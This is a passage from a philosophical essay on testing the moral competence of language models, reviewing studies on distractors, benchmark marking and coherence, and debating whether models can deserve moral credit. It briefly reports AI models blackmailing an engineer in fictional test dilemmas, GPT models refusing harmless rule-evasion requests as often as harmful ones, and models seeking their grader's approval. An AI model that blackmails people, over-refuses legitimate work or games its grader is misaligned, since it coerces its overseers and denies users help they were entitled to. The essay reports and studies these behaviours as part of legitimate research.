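The two also differ over motive. An advice columnist might care only about her salary. If her editor can tell good advice from bad, she will search every letter for what matters morally and give excellent answers. She is morally competent by this definition, because the relevant considerations determine what she writes, but her motive is no better than that of Kant's shopkeeper. A reward-seeking model could be competent in the same way if its grader rewarded sound moral judgement. Competence therefore can't be enough for moral worth, but it may be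 enough for some of Haas and colleagues' purposes, such as predicting what a model will do, at least as long as good answers are rewarded.

### What the tests have to rule out

Haas and colleagues call the first obstacle the facsimile problem. A model's internal operations may have the same structure as moral reasoning, or they may be "some facsimile of that process" that usually produces the correct output. A child who has memorised a page of sums looks like a child who can add until someone sets a new sum. Models' training data includes most of the moral test questions people have devised and the commentary on them, so correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of moral reasoning.

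Researchers can test for this by asking unfamiliar questions that a model that only imitates moral reasoning would probably get wrong. One example in *Nature* concerns an unusual sperm donation within a family. A model might condemn it for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest, although artificial insemination doesn't involve sex between relatives. Researchers can also ask the same question in different formats, since some models have given opposite answers depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Or they can challenge a correct answer. A model that abandons it after any objection probably wasn't relying on the relevant considerations, though a model should change its answer in response to a good objection.

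A second obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations can affect what someone ought to do, and their importance depends on the context. Haas and colleagues propose systematically changing the details of a case, some morally relevant and others not. The man's lie is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday, so changing the day should not change the model's answer. If he adds that his wife has panic attacks when people surprise her, the answer should change. Philosophers use much the same method when they ask what Jean would have done about the ex-boyfriend.

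The third obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life such as medicine and friendship, and the same few models serve people everywhere. May and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also complicates the comparison with the right-reasons thesis, which assumes that something makes an action right. If reasonable people disagree about what that is, they will also disagree about whether a model responded to it.

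A sufficiently good facsimile would pass all these tests. That is less worrying than it sounds, because a process that correctly handles every new case and every relevant change in the details has much of the structure of moral reasoning. But the columnist would pass the tests too.

### Relevant features among irrelevant details

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. They compared six language models with people on all five.

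The first experiment used twelve vignettes from published research. Twenty-two members of the public and the models answered questions about them. Another 590 people then saw pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five abilities. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any ability, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

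The models may have seen published vignettes in training, and the facts that matter have already been picked out for them. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and ignore the weather, whereas a vignette usually leaves the weather out. The second experiment therefore used twelve newly written scenarios, which had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. It also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the pairs.

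For the first ability, identifying the relevant features, the table converts the published estimates into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the ordinary person's.

| | Published vignettes | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
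| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that tests with tidy vignettes overestimate models' moral reasoning, because a large part of such reasoning is finding what matters.

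The inference is plausible, but the scenarios in the second experiment were new as well as cluttered, so the models may have lost their advantage because they could no longer rely on memory. The models were also not competing with a typical person, because the researchers entered the best of several human answers to each vignette but the first answer from each model. The researchers did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. The judges thought the philosophers' answers no better than anyone else's, which may show that expertise adds little here or that the judges didn't recognise it.

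### Newer models

Those six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones on 1,000 short cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again with an emotional story placed before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an unrelated chat history. These distractions often changed how many features a model listed but hardly changed their content, according to a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

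This suggests that distractions don't much affect the newer models' answers, but a stable answer isn't necessarily correct. A model that mentioned harm and honesty in every case would be perfectly stable. To show that models do well on the cases without distractions, the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people. Lazar, one of the leaders of this research, concedes in an overview, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, that the test may not be discriminating enough, though the distractions did badly disrupt one very small model's answers.

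Another experiment with emotional stories was less reassuring. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. They asked for verdicts, such as whether an action was good, wrong or acceptable, whereas the study of 1,000 cases asked for lists of features. Both results could be right, since a model might name the same features with or without a sad story about a stranger and still reach a different verdict after reading it. That would be a serious failure of competence, because something other than the features it named would have changed its verdict.

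*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) challenges another pessimistic result. Philosophers had written detailed marking criteria for a set of moral dilemmas called MoReBench, and even the best models' answers met only about 60–75% of them. Zhu and Lazar point out that the models were asked to write answers, whereas the philosophers were writing criteria. When they asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the models included 84–89% of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After they rewrote these criteria, the average score of thirteen models' original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

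The study is good evidence that the low scores partly reflected the marking, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Four much smaller models included 81–86% of the philosophers' points in their criteria, although their answers to the dilemmas had scored only 54–58%. A model can apparently list what usually matters in a dilemma without being able to apply the list well. The leading models also raised many points that the philosophers hadn't, but most of these concerned framing the problem, giving practical guidance or admitting uncertainty. On consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers and the models missed about the same number of each other's points.

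Zhu and Lazar also used language models to match, mark and rewrite the criteria. In the study of 1,000 cases, Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, compare this practice to having students mark each other's homework, because a model can judge moral sensitivity only if it already has some. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

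### Verdicts and the reasoning behind them

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one had the models give verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues think matching such a standard is the wrong goal, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions and there is often no single answer to match. Combining the opinions of a crowd can also produce an inconsistent or plainly unreasonable set of judgements.

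Even where a question has a right answer, a system can give that answer without reasoning well. *Discerning What Matters* uses the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not be good at mathematics.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, as we do with each other. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They think justification is especially important because it lets others know what to expect. If the model tells the man that he may lie because his wife will be glad, it should also object to a lie that she would resent.

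This works only if the model bases its verdict on the justification it gives, which was also in doubt for the Claude models trained on reasons. Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on the justifications. One way to find out would be to remove the consideration the model cited and see whether its verdict changes. If the model still approves of the lie after being told that the wife hates surprises, her pleasure was probably not the basis of its verdict.

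Tests of reasoning are also limited as tests of moral worth, because people can act for good reasons that they can't articulate. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. Huck has very little analytical competence but seems to have some practical competence. The reverse may be true of a language model. The Claude models that blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

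In another study, which comes closer to testing practical competence, Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Such a model does the right thing when it refuses a harmful request, but the comparison suggests that it is responding to the existence of a rule and not to its justification. xAI's Grok tended to help with both kinds, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better.

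Lazar also wants a model's judgements to fit together. One test offers the model a choice between two outcomes, then improves one step by step, for instance by increasing the number of people it saves. A coherent model should choose that outcome at least as often after each improvement. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10%. Lazar thinks coherence gives some reason to expect a model to act on its stated justifications in unfamiliar situations. Coherence is less obviously necessary for moral worth, since people with muddled values sometimes do something that deserves credit.

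### Whether a model could deserve credit

A model might pass all these tests and still not be the kind of thing that can earn credit. A car's automatic brakes respond reliably to pedestrians, but nobody gives the car moral credit. Snoswell and colleagues avoid the issue by stipulating that when a model fails to do what it ought, any blame falls on its user or developer. Perhaps the credit for a model's good advice belongs to its developers too. If so, the reason can't be only that they trained it, since parents train their children and the children can still deserve credit for what they do.

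Sliwa raises a deeper doubt with the example of an agent programmed to respond perfectly to the features that make actions right, but incapable of guilt or indignation. It comforts people in distress, keeps its promises and never gives a consideration more weight than it deserves. Sliwa suggests that it may still not be a moral agent. If she is right, its actions have no moral worth, so responding to right-making features is not enough for moral worth.

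The example fits her view that moral worth requires a concern to do right. Guilt and indignation seem to involve the thought that someone has done wrong, and an agent that responded only to pain and promises might never have that thought. Since it responds perfectly, it would have nothing to feel guilty about, but it would still see people wrong each other. It might see a murder, like a landslide, only as a harm to prevent.

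It is less clear that the feelings themselves matter. Suppose a brain injury leaves a nurse unable to feel guilt or indignation. She still recognises cruelty as wrong, reports a colleague who mistreats patients, and makes amends when she has been careless. It would be harsh to deny that she is a moral agent. But if her judgements and conduct are enough, Sliwa's agent may need only the same judgements. Language models already express such judgements fluently. They also apologise fluently, so an apology proves little. Lazar raises the possibility that models' moral judgements involve internal circuits that work like emotions. Such a circuit might have some of the effects of guilt, for example by leading a model to repair harm it had caused, whether or not the model felt anything.

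The right-reasons view requires less than Sliwa does. Markovits requires no moral beliefs, so lacking the concept of wrongdoing does not by itself rule an agent out. But the agent must still act for a reason, which takes more than responding to a fact, as the example of the car's brakes shows. On Arpaly's version, the agent must also care about the person it helps.

Sliwa's agent could match any human being on two of Arpaly's three signs of deep concern: noticing what matters and being hard to stop. The third sign, feeling, is harder for it to show. The grieving philanthropist may care about others while he is numb, but he has felt something in the past and probably will again. It is an open question whether an agent that never feels anything could care about anyone. Howard's account may be easier for a machine to satisfy, because it requires a good goal, such as helping someone, and a goal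 might not depend on feeling. We would then have to find out whether a particular model's goal is to help the user or to satisfy its grader, which we can't learn from tests of moral competence.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that at least some important moral capacities don't require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two moral powers make someone a full and equal member of society. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a non-sentient AI system could in principle have both powers. They don't believe current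 systems have either, and they expect future systems to acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in.

If a non-sentient system could have a sense of justice, then lacking feelings would not by itself prevent Sliwa's agent from being moved by justice. Sliwa might answer that a sense of justice requires feelings. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls closely connected it with guilt and indignation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on the later *Political Liberalism*, which tries to avoid controversial claims about the mind, and they expect some of their arguments would fail on the earlier account. They acknowledge that many readers would rather give up Rawls's conception of the person than accept artificial persons, an option one of them had briefly defended in earlier work.

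Their conclusion also concerns a person's standing rather than the moral worth of actions. Rawls's conception determines who has the standing of an equal citizen and can make claims on others. Someone can have that standing without ever doing anything that deserves esteem, and Kant's shopkeeper may be an example. The small boy who gives his biscuit to a crying friend seems to deserve credit, although his moral powers are barely developed.

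Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that a person exercises the two powers over a lifetime, so it is doubtful that a model copy that runs for only a few minutes could be a person, even if it were sentient. But moral worth doesn't obviously require a long life. If such a copy could care about the man's wife, it might deserve credit for warning him that she hates surprises, even if it stopped running as soon as he closed the window.
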